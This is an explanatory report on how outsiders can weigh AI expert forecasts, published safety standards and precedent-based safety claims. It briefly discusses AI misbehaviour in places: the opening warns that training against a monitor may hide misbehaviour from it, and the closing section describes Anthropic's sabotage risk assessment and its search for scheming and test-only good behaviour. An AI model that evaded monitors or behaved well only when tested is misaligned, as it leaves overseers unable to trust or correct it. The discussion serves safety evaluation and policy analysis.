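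Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue with unwashed hands, which infected the patients and made his predictions come true. A safety team could be misled in a similar way if it used the same monitor to train a model and to check it. Reports of misbehaviour would fall whether the training removed the misbehaviour or only the signs that the monitor can detect, and the team would grow more confident in either case.

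Most professionals are skilled at only part of their job, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Auditors who do well with hard data, such as the sums customers owe, may do much worse at recognising fraud. A virologist knows how hard it is to grow a virus but may have no idea how quickly language models will improve.

When cues are weak, a simple formula is often more accurate than a person. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies comparing the two, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, the clinicians in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency, because people often judge the same case differently on different days. For AI, an obvious formula is to extend the trend in past test scores. An expert who predicts a sharp departure from that trend should be able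 to explain why, although a trend line will fail when conditions change.

### Backing one's own view against the experts

An outsider needs a policy for cases where they have thought hard about a question and disagree with the view most experts share. Two writers close to the AI safety community published opposite policies in 2017.

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any one equally competent person. Lewis's main argument is from symmetry, and uses an example in which Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed, yet Adam is 80% confident that a tree is an oak and Beatrice only 40%. A bystander who knew nothing about trees would have no reason to favour either and would settle on 60%. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should do the same, since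 each is equally likely to be mistaken. If Adam then raises his confidence again because the leaves look oak-like to him, he counts the leaves twice, because they were already part of his 80%. When others know much more than Adam, his opinion should count for almost nothing.

Outsiders often object that the experts are biased, to which Lewis replies, "How are you better?" Economists may have ideological biases, but so do amateurs, who also know less economics. A critic who shows that the experts forecast badly has gained little unless the critic forecasts better. Someone who thinks they have found a point the experts missed can publish it and see whether any experts change their minds.

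Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, rejects this policy, which he calls "modest epistemology" in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He looks instead at what experts stand to gain by being right. He would not bet against a share price, because traders who know better can make money by correcting it. Officials at the Bank of Japan had no such reward for improving monetary policy, so he felt able to side with economics bloggers who thought the policy was far too tight. He believed the Bank's mistake had cost Japan trillions of dollars. He doesn't think everyone should reason this way about everything, and in a later chapter, *Living in an Inadequate World*, he warns that sloppy reasoners will detect a broken institution every time they look for one.

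Yudkowsky's leading example turned out to be weak. Japan loosened its monetary policy in 2013, and he took what followed as confirmation of his view. Barnett (2023), in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, disagrees, arguing that Japan's real growth did not jump as much as it should have if the earlier policy had been as serious a mistake as Yudkowsky claimed. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that inflation never rose much either, so Japan never properly tried the policy he favoured. Even if they are right, his prediction was never tested, so it gives little support for overruling a central bank. This fits Lewis's view that the best-regarded contrarians' bold guesses are right more often than chance would predict but still wrong more often than not.

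A serious difficulty with Lewis's policy is that somebody has to decide who the experts are. Suppose an outsider in the early 1940s had asked whether anyone would soon build an explosive many orders of magnitude more powerful than any in existence. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To pick the physicists, the outsider would already have to recognize that the question was about physics. Lewis admits that such choices begin to look like judging the matter for oneself. He suggests watching which group persuades the other when they talk, and being unsure of everything if that fails. The same difficulty arises with AI risk, where machine-learning researchers, safety specialists, economists and professional forecasters all have some claim to expertise.

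Yudkowsky is right that nobody can defer without using some judgement of their own, but the evidence favours Lewis on where to use it. Outsiders seem to do less damage when they choose among experts and decide how much to trust each than when they overrule all of them.

Lewis also advises experts to state what they would think if they had never heard anyone else's number. Suppose Adam announces 80%, Beatrice takes account of his opinion and announces 60% instead of her own 40%, and Charlie, who looked at the tree for himself, announces 40%. The three announcements average 60%, but the three independent readings average only 53%, because the announcements count Adam's opinion one and a half times. Experts who publish a probability of AI catastrophe could prevent this by following the same advice.

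### How AI forecasters have done

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, ran a tournament on existential risks in 2022. It recruited 80 experts in AI and other fields and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions, mostly on politics and economics. Participants made forecasts and spent months in teams trying to persuade one another. In 2025 the Institute scored the questions that had come due, four of which concerned AI. Three were about the best scores by mid-2025 on benchmarks of mathematics problems, exam questions across many subjects, and comprehension of long texts. The fourth was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to each actual outcome.

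| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress all four times, and the superforecasters did so by more. These misses should count for less than four independent errors, since a single mistake about the general speed of AI progress could have caused all of them. Across all the questions that had resolved, including those not about AI, the Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups. Knowledge of AI apparently helped on the AI questions, and general forecasting skill did not make up for a lack of it.

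The Institute's newer expert panel also seems to be underestimating AI progress. Its median forecast for 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of very difficult competitive-programming problems, was 14%, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of these problems. The organisers keep issuing new sets, on which a model may do worse, so the size of the error is still uncertain.

AI experts and superforecasters disagree widely on long-range questions. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Months of paid argument did little to narrow the gap, so an outsider can't decide whom to trust here by watching who persuades whom, as Lewis suggests. Track records don't help either, because participants who were more accurate on the short-term questions did not hold systematically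 different views about long-term risk.

Experts' forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts, a research group in California, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences several times since 2016, and 2,778 of them answered in 2023. The 2023 survey asked some of them when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others when machines could do the same for every *occupation*, and their combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is little more than a collection of tasks, so the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording. The researchers also give later dates when asked how likely something is by a certain year than when asked for the year by which it reaches a certain probability.

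The same survey asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%. When the question specified that this would happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI, the median rose to 10%. Different people from the same population answered the two questions, but the second median should not be higher, because a disaster with one specific cause cannot be more probable than the same disaster from any cause. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for machines that can do every task also moved from 2060 to 2047. An outsider can conclude that many AI researchers take extinction seriously, but should put much less trust in the 5% figure, because adding a few words to the question can double it.

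### Forecasts of what AI does for the people who use it

Experts who underestimate test scores can still overestimate what the models accomplish in practice. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced software developers to work on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists whom METR consulted expected a cut of 39%, and machine-learning researchers 38%. The tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

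The developers did not notice, and after finishing they believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. They had years of practice, but a developer does each task only once and never sees how long it would have taken the other way. They lacked the feedback that Kahneman and Klein require, though they probably felt they were getting it every day.

In February 2026, METR reported on a larger follow-up, in which developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI and newly recruited developers took 4% less. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR thought both probably understated the benefit, because some developers now refused to work without AI and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. The experts were badly wrong about the tools of early 2025 but may have been less wrong about those of a year later. It is therefore a mistake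 to cite the 19% slowdown as a finding about current tools.

Experts in biology have underestimated how soon capable models would arrive, and test scores have been a poor guide to what novices can do with those models. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory problems. Most of the experts did not expect AI to do this before 2030. But when the Institute and SecureBio ran the comparison, they found that OpenAI's o3, released within months of the survey in April 2025, appeared to have reached that level already.

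Nobody can check the accuracy of the 1.5% itself, but a laboratory trial bears on part of the reasoning behind it. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use AI models as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet. According to the results, published in 2026, 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of the group without AI. The excellent test scores of that summer's models therefore did not mean that they could turn novices into competent virologists.

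The trial is weaker evidence of no effect than the percentages suggest. They represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one or two more successes in the lower-scoring group would have reversed the order. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A modest benefit to novices is therefore quite possible, and newer models may give a larger one. The trial also provides little evidence about how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills.

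### Which claims have earned trust

Experts have earned the most trust when they report what a particular model did in a particular test, especially if a second team has found the same thing by another method. Red-teamers who say they got past a model's safeguards deserve even more trust, since they can show the prompt that worked. Their failed attempts deserve less weight, because they may have stopped too early.

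Experts' forecasts of AI test scores a year or two ahead deserve some trust, but they have mostly been too low, so an outsider would have done better to treat the median forecast as a low estimate. This correction is based on only a few years of unusually rapid progress, and it would make forecasts worse if progress slowed. AI specialists have been the better guides on these questions. Specialists in a particular danger, such as virologists, may be as surprised as anyone by how fast AI improves.

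For claims about how much AI helps its users, a randomised trial of the models in question should outweigh both expert opinion and users' own impressions. Few such trials exist, and they go out of date quickly. Without one, a developer who says its model gives novices no meaningful help with a weapon is inferring this from tests, as is a critic who says it helps them a great deal.

No group's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe this century has earned trust. AI experts put it at 3% and superforecasters at 0.38%, an eightfold difference, and neither group's record on shorter-term questions shows which estimate is more accurate. This uncertainty does not justify treating the risk as zero. Regulators who need a number would do better to check whether a decision makes sense at both figures than to pick the group whose answer they prefer.

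## What does meeting a published standard show, and who writes the standards?

An outsider who can't tell which expert to trust may prefer to ask whether a company meets a published standard. An auditor can check the company against the standard and issue a certificate, so the outsider doesn't have to judge anyone's character or track record. But the outsider is still deferring to the auditor and to the committee that wrote the standard, and the certificate is of little use to someone who doesn't know what it certifies.

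### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, opens with three clauses on scope and vocabulary. The requirements are in the other seven:

| Clause | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide which of its activities the system covers and whose expectations matter |
| 5. Leadership | Have top management adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities |
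| 6. Planning | Set objectives, and plan how to assess risks and effects on people and society |
| 7. Support | Provide money, skilled staff and records |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the planned assessments and safeguards, and repeat them when things change |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Measure results, run internal audits and report to management |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failures and keep improving the system |

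An annex lists 38 controls, or specific safeguards, and the company must justify in writing any that it leaves out. Under one control, the company decides for itself how to verify and validate its AI systems and what counts as passing, which is about as close as the standard comes to testing a model.

Suppose one developer decides that its model may answer up to 5% of dangerous questions about weapons, while another sets its limit at 0.1%. Each writes down its limit, tests its model, stays just within the limit and records the result. An auditor could give both companies the same certificate, although one model answers dangerous questions roughly fifty times as often as the other.

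The clauses in the table make up a management system, which is what the auditor certifies. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The models it has released since then did not exist during that audit. Auditors normally return every year, but they review the procedures, and a company can release several models between visits.

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, is looser still. It divides risk management into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out where a system might do harm), measure (test for that harm) and manage (act on the results). The framework is voluntary, NIST issues no certificates for it, and each organisation decides how much risk to tolerate. A company that claims to "align" with the framework may have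 done a great deal of testing or very little.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI deals much more directly with the model itself. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to testing their most capable models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, and to sending the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The tests must also meet scientific standards, including reproducibility. But signing doesn't show that a model passed any of these tests. The developer sets the levels of risk it will accept, though it must justify them to the AI Office, which is a regulator, unlike an ISO auditor.

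### What counts as compliance in EU law

Companies and their advisers often write as though any respected standard "ensures compliance" with the EU's AI Act. The Act itself treats these documents very differently:

| Document | Effect under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None of its own |
| NIST framework | None |
| Code of Practice | A developer may rely on it to demonstrate compliance |
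| Harmonised standard, once cited in the EU's Official Journal | Presumption of conformity with the requirements that it covers |

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised body writes at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the Official Journal. Under Article 40, a system that meets the standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities assume it meets the parts of the law that the standard covers. A regulator who doubts the system then has to make the case against it. Under Articles 53 and 55, a developer that signs the Code must still show that it complies, but it can rely on the Code to do so until a harmonised standard for general-purpose models exists. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did in 2025, must show the Commission another adequate means of complying.

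The presumption has limits. The European Commission's request to the standards bodies describes it as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which set requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff. But the first standard that the European bodies finished for the Act, EN 18286, is for quality management, which falls under Article 17. The Commission has discussed standards for that article as though they could give a presumption too. It is therefore unclear how much legal protection EN 18286 gives under the Act's 2024 wording.

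Under Article 82 of the Act, national authorities can order a provider to fix or withdraw a high-risk system that meets every requirement but still threatens health, safety or fundamental rights. For most high-risk systems, the Act lets the provider assess its own compliance with no outside check before sale, so a claim that such a system "meets the European standard" may reflect only the seller's opinion.

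### What certification has predicted in older industries

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new to have much of a track record, so the best evidence about certificates comes from other fields. Most American hospitals pay a private body to inspect and accredit them (here "accredit" means approving the hospital, not an auditor), while the rest rely on inspections by state agencies. In *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals*, Lam, Figueroa and colleagues (2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected ones, using records of about 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over.

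Accredited hospitals had a 30-day death rate of 10.2% among patients admitted for 15 common medical conditions, against 10.6% at unaccredited hospitals. The difference of four deaths per 1,000 admissions would be large if accreditation prevented them, but it did not meet the strict threshold for significance that the researchers had set in advance. The death rate after six common types of surgery was 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients (22.4% against 23.2%), but patients rated them slightly lower (3.2 stars against 3.4).

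The study shows that elderly patients could learn very little from a private certificate that they could not already learn from a state inspection. It can't show that inspection is useless, because every hospital in it faced some kind of inspection. It was also observational, so unmeasured differences between the hospitals could have hidden a real benefit or created a false one.

ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, has the same basic structure as ISO/IEC 42001. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies to compare those that adopted ISO 9001 with those that didn't. The adopters were much more likely to stay in business. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment and wages also grew faster. Safety improved much less clearly. Adopters became slightly more likely to report no injuries, but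 the total cost of injuries did not fall detectably.

Matching cannot rule out that well-run, ambitious companies are more eager to get certificates. That matters for judging whether the standard works, but less for a customer, who can use a certificate to pick out good companies even if it did nothing to make them good. The problem for AI safety is that the certificate was a better sign of commercial success than of safety.

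Meeting a process standard is strong evidence of a result if someone has already shown that the process produces it. For example, microbiologists have measured how long bacteria survive at a given temperature, so an auditor can treat a hospital steriliser's log as evidence that the instruments are sterile. Nobody has shown that any process produces a model that never deceives its users. An auditor can confirm that a developer held its risk meetings and ran its tests, but can only guess how the meetings affected the model's behaviour.

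A certificate that careless companies can easily get reveals little, as does a pass from an evaluator who misses most dangerous models. Failing an easy standard reveals more, but companies do not usually publicize their failures. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and that 90% of careful applicants and 60% of careless ones obtain the certificate. A certified developer then has a 60% chance of being careful, while one that failed has only a 20% chance.

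### How a draft becomes law, more or less

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI in 2021 and named it JTC 21. The national standards bodies send delegations to it and appoint the experts who draft its texts. A harmonised standard for the AI Act normally takes five steps:

1. The Commission asks for it. It sent its first request in May 2023 and an amended one in 2025, once the Act had passed.
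2. A working group of experts writes a draft.
3. The national bodies hold a public Enquiry, in which anyone may comment on the draft.
4. The national bodies take a Formal Vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the text.
5. The Commission checks the text against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal.

Only the last step gives the standard legal effect. The European Commission described the checklist it uses in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The checklist says that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. That last criterion is awkward for any management standard, although the Act itself requires a management system.

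The European Commission has already rejected one candidate standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as unsuitable for Article 17 of the EU AI Act because the standard and the Act define "risk" differently. According to the Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), ISO understands risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with health, safety and fundamental rights. This slightly understates the scope of ISO/IEC 42001, which also includes assessing effects on individuals and society. But a company that treats harm to the public as one business risk among many can weigh it against profit, which the Act does not allow.

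After the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can object that the standard falls short of the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, so it rules on complaints about its own decision. Consumer groups and trade unions do not have this right to object, but they can comment during the Enquiry, and a few sit on the committee without a vote.

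JTC 21 has run very late. *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the European Union, 2025), a presentation by the committee's secretariat to national officials, gives the first deadline as April 2025. The second was August 2026, when most of the high-risk duties were due to begin. The presentation attributes the delay to the difficulty of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard.

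In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the development of standards. A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the Enquiry could skip the Formal Vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) presented this as an exceptional measure that kept the process open, but acknowledged that if a draft skips the vote, the committee will deal with comments from the Enquiry in the *next* version. A flawed text may therefore acquire legal force before the committee deals with a serious but unpopular objection to it. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned that the shortcut could undermine consensus.

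Legislators eventually passed an amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus, that took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) list the "delayed preparation of standards" among the reasons. This sets an uncomfortable precedent, because a company that dislikes the duties now knows that slow drafting can postpone them, and its employees may sit on the drafting committee.

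EN 18286 came out that same month, about fifteen months after the original deadline (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). The Commission's decision to cite the standard made it applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The standards on risk management and the trustworthiness of AI systems were still in draft when Luxembourg's quality portal, Portail Qualité, listed the committee's work. So the Europeans, too, finished the standard on how a company organises itself before the ones on what its product does.

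### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish the names of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks business lobbying in Brussels, went looking for them on LinkedIn. It found 143 people who claimed, or whose colleagues claimed for them, to take part in the committee's work. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) breaks them down:

| Background | People | Share |
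|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

The group's headline figure of 55% is the sum of the first two rows. Nearly a quarter of the company employees worked for American corporations, including four each from Microsoft and IBM.

The method has obvious weaknesses, and the group admits most of them. It could not confirm every claim of membership, and the Commission counted more than 200 registered experts. Consultants also seem more likely than civil servants to advertise that they help write a standard, because it can attract clients and civil servants have almost no reason to mention it. The group, however, sees no reason to think that some kinds of member advertise themselves more than others.

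The committee's own inclusiveness group sent out a questionnaire in March 2025 and got a different result. According to the European Commission, it showed that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The same committee could produce both results if many consultants described themselves as independents, because even in the campaigners' count, 62% of the people did not work for an ordinary company. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that only insiders can open, so outsiders can't check how it sorted people or how many answered.

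In January 2025 the European Commission acknowledged that industry held a majority on the standards committee, and called this "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical". It has since added that the companies that must follow the standards are also their main users. Technical expertise is a good reason to include industry when designing tests, because someone who has never trained a model will struggle to say which tests are feasible, and a requirement that no engineer can carry out protects nobody. It is a poor reason to let industry decide what result is good enough, since much of what the committee has to settle is not technical. For example, a data scientist can measure how often a hiring program wrongly rejects women, but has no special authority to decide what error rate is acceptable.

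Headcounts also don't show who decides the votes. National delegations vote on the drafts, and each takes its position from a committee at home, which a multinational can join wherever it has an office. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry supplied more than half the members of the French, British and Dutch committees. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries raising their hands to voice very similar opinions, until "you realise they all have the same line manager". Their agreement, like that of the followers of Goldman's guru, adds nothing to the original opinion, but each of them counts towards a consensus that becomes law.

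An officer on one national committee told the campaigners that about twenty people keep track of the work and at most five actually write the standards. In so small a group, one determined person without a company behind them can have a lot of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, chairs the working group that produced EN 18286, and the consumer body ANEC took part in the drafting from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The EU funds some of this participation. ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year and the European Trade Union Confederation €366,000, but this money has to cover standards for every kind of product.

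### Rules from outside the standards bodies

The request to JTC 21 concerns high-risk systems, so the rules for frontier models have come from elsewhere. For the Code of Practice, the Commission's AI Office invited applications and chose independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. It looked for relevant expertise, no financial interest in the outcome, and a balance of countries and sexes. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who had warned publicly about catastrophic risks from AI, chaired one group. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired another.

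Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part, and the chairs turned the contributions into successive drafts between November 2024 and July 2025. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, and Corporate Europe Observatory complained that other participants were absent from them. An important difference from JTC 21 is that companies could argue with the people writing the text, but their employees did not write it. The public also knew who wrote the text and could take Bengio's known opinions into account when reading it, which is impossible with an anonymous committee.

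Developers have also written guidance for themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published a report on using outside assessors. It distinguishes three jobs an assessor might do: confirm the developer's own work, test the model by different methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The report sensibly suggests that assessors repeat tests whose results fell close to a danger threshold, and it warns reviewers to watch for developers who treat an absence of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

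But the report describes "current and emerging practices rather than prescribed standards", and it lets the developer decide when to bring in assessors and how deep they should go, so no company could fail to meet it. It is a useful record of what developers find workable, and someone writing a standard later could borrow from it. A developer that cites it as a standard is citing a description of what its own industry already does.

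Nine countries and the EU have been working together on guidance for evaluators. Their group began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It completed its first best-practice document around a meeting in Seoul in the summer of 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's *Best Practice* tells evaluators to define what they want to measure before they choose a test, to check whether the test measures it, and to record every change they make. It also tells them to compare a sample of marks with human judgements when a computer program marks the answers.

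Those rules are sensible, but their scope is narrow. The document covers automated tests built by others, mostly tests of what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to defeat a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, trials of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, and how to interpret the results. Much of its advice applies to AI agents too, but it refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing them. An evaluator could therefore follow all of its advice and still have nothing to report on the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, or on whether a model would help a novice build a virus. The governments plan to cover agents next.

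### Shopping for a friendly certifier

With so many standards documents available, a company can look for one that suits it. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyzes what happens when a product's owner chooses who will certify it. In the model, buyers don't know how good the product is. A certifier finds out and decides whether to endorse it, and some certifiers care more than others about the owner's profits. Buyers know how much each certifier favors the owner, and they trust an endorsement less when it comes from one that favors the owner more.

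Suppose, using invented numbers, that the benefit of a product to its buyers could be anything from −3 to +2, with every value equally likely. Buyers would lose 0.5 on average, so without an endorsement they stay away. A strict certifier endorses the product only if the benefit is above zero, which happens 40% of the time. A more lenient one endorses anything above −2, which happens 80% of the time. Buyers who see the lenient certifier's endorsement know only that the benefit is between −2 and +2, so they expect to break even, which is just enough to persuade them to buy. The owner therefore goes to the lenient certifier, and half of the products it endorses leave their buyers worse off.

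A less promising product might have a benefit anywhere from −4 to +1. If the same friendly certifier endorses it, buyers expect to lose 0.5 and refuse. The owner then needs a stricter certifier, one that endorses nothing below −1, and has only a 40% chance of getting its endorsement. So the weaker a product looks beforehand, the stricter the certifier its owner needs. The owner can instead make a concession, such as a lower price. A concession worth 1 to buyers makes this product equivalent to the first, so the friendly certifier's endorsement is again enough. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2007), in *The Rules of Standard-Setting Organizations*, found this pattern among real standards bodies, where those friendlier to technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them.

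In this model, a well-regarded AI developer can use a lenient standard, while a distrusted developer has to submit to a strict one. This is somewhat reassuring, because reputation and scrutiny partly make up for each other, but it holds only if buyers know how lenient each certifier is. If they believe every certifier is strict, a developer can choose the most lenient one and lose nothing. Few customers could explain how an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate differs from conformity with a harmonised standard, so this second case probably describes AI better at present.

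EU law keeps companies from simply choosing the easiest standard, since only a standard that the Commission has requested and cited gives a presumption of conformity. But there is still pressure to bring a friendlier body's text into the official standard. By the end of 2023, CEN had taken 35% of its standards directly from ISO, and CENELEC had taken 81% from ISO's electrical counterpart. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies dominate the international work on AI even more than the European work, and one described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use ISO/IEC 42001 as Europe's quality management standard. The dispute held up work on the European standard for more than a year. The push failed because the Commission could check ISO/IEC 42001 against a legal text. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised to establish standards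 among themselves, and those standards don't have to meet any such text.

### Reading the finished text

Standards bodies make money by selling their documents, and for years a European who wanted to read the detail of a safety law might have had to buy it. Two nonprofit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toys. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' copyright. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against the Commission. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that the public interest in free access to the law overrides the commercial interest in selling it.

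The ruling matters more for AI than it did for toys, because an outsider can now compare what a standard requires with what a company claims about it. The Commission interprets its duty to disclose a standard as beginning when the Official Journal cites it, so anyone should now be able to ask the Commission for EN 18286. An academic who finds a loophole can publish it, and a government or the Parliament can use the finding in a formal objection.

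But all of this comes after the text has legal force. The European Commission argues that drafts, minutes and expert contributions are not law and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies commercially. It has also declined to apply its own expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to the committee, because those rules would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, and the committee needs such people. CEN and CENELEC point to a public website and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers, which they describe as more than is customary.

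In a letter of 30 April 2026, published with the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the Court had ruled only on finished standards and had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. She asked the Commission to explain what powers it has to demand more openness during drafting. Until drafting becomes more open, a reader of EN 18286 can see what it requires of a company but can't find out from the public record who proposed a given requirement, who wanted a stricter one, or who employed them.

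## When is precedent a good guide to safety?

Standards bodies take years to finish a standard, while developers release new models every few months. A developer with no finished standard to cite often argues from precedent, for example by saying that its new model is much like an earlier one it released without harm. People also argue from precedent when they say that governments should regulate AI as they regulate aviation, finance or medicine, but that argument needs quite different evidence.

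### What a clean record shows

An earlier model's record is a good guide to a new model's safety if the developer tested the earlier model well, people would have noticed any harm it did, and the new model differs little from it in whatever could make the new one dangerous.

Whether people would have noticed depends on the harm. If a model often deleted its users' files, millions of people would find out within days, so a year without complaints would be excellent evidence. But a model can carry a real risk of catastrophe and still have a perfect record. Suppose each release has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of ten releases without a disaster would be 60% (0.95¹⁰). Someone who began by thinking a 5% risk and no risk were equally likely should still put the probability of the 5% risk at 37% after ten harmless releases.

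### The EU's test for a similar model

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns this reasoning into a rule. A developer picks a "safe reference model" and compares the new model with it, one risk at a time. A model can serve as the reference if:

1. it went on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has its report;
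2. the developer knows enough about how it works, which the Code assumes for the developer's own models;
3. there are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if:

1. the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about;
2. the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, ignoring negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk;
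3. no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards is likely to raise the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen.

If a model qualifies, its developer can skip outside evaluation before release and need not give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the six-monthly update of its report to the AI Office. The developer must justify to the AI Office its comparison with the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months, a long time in this industry, to find another one or do the work it skipped.

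The rule suits families of models. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the FAR.AI website, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. Once the company has shown that Opus is safe, it can rely on that result for Sonnet if Sonnet has similar safeguards. This seems reasonable, and it leaves evaluators more time for the model most likely to be dangerous.

The rule's weakness is that it considers only "known" differences. A developer that tests a new model lightly will know of fewer differences, and so can more easily qualify for reduced testing. To counter this, the Code calls for a wide safety margin where information is lacking, but the developer decides how wide.

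### How a developer argues from continuity

Anthropic (2025) made an argument of this kind in a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage, meaning harmful acts on its own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible", partly because Opus 4 resembled an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Researchers inside and outside the company had spent at least several person-years looking for dangerous goals in Sonnet 3.7. The model had been bad at subtle scheming even when testers tried to make it scheme, and its behaviour hadn't changed in any major way after release. Anthropic would have expected a change if its training tended to produce models that behaved well only during tests.

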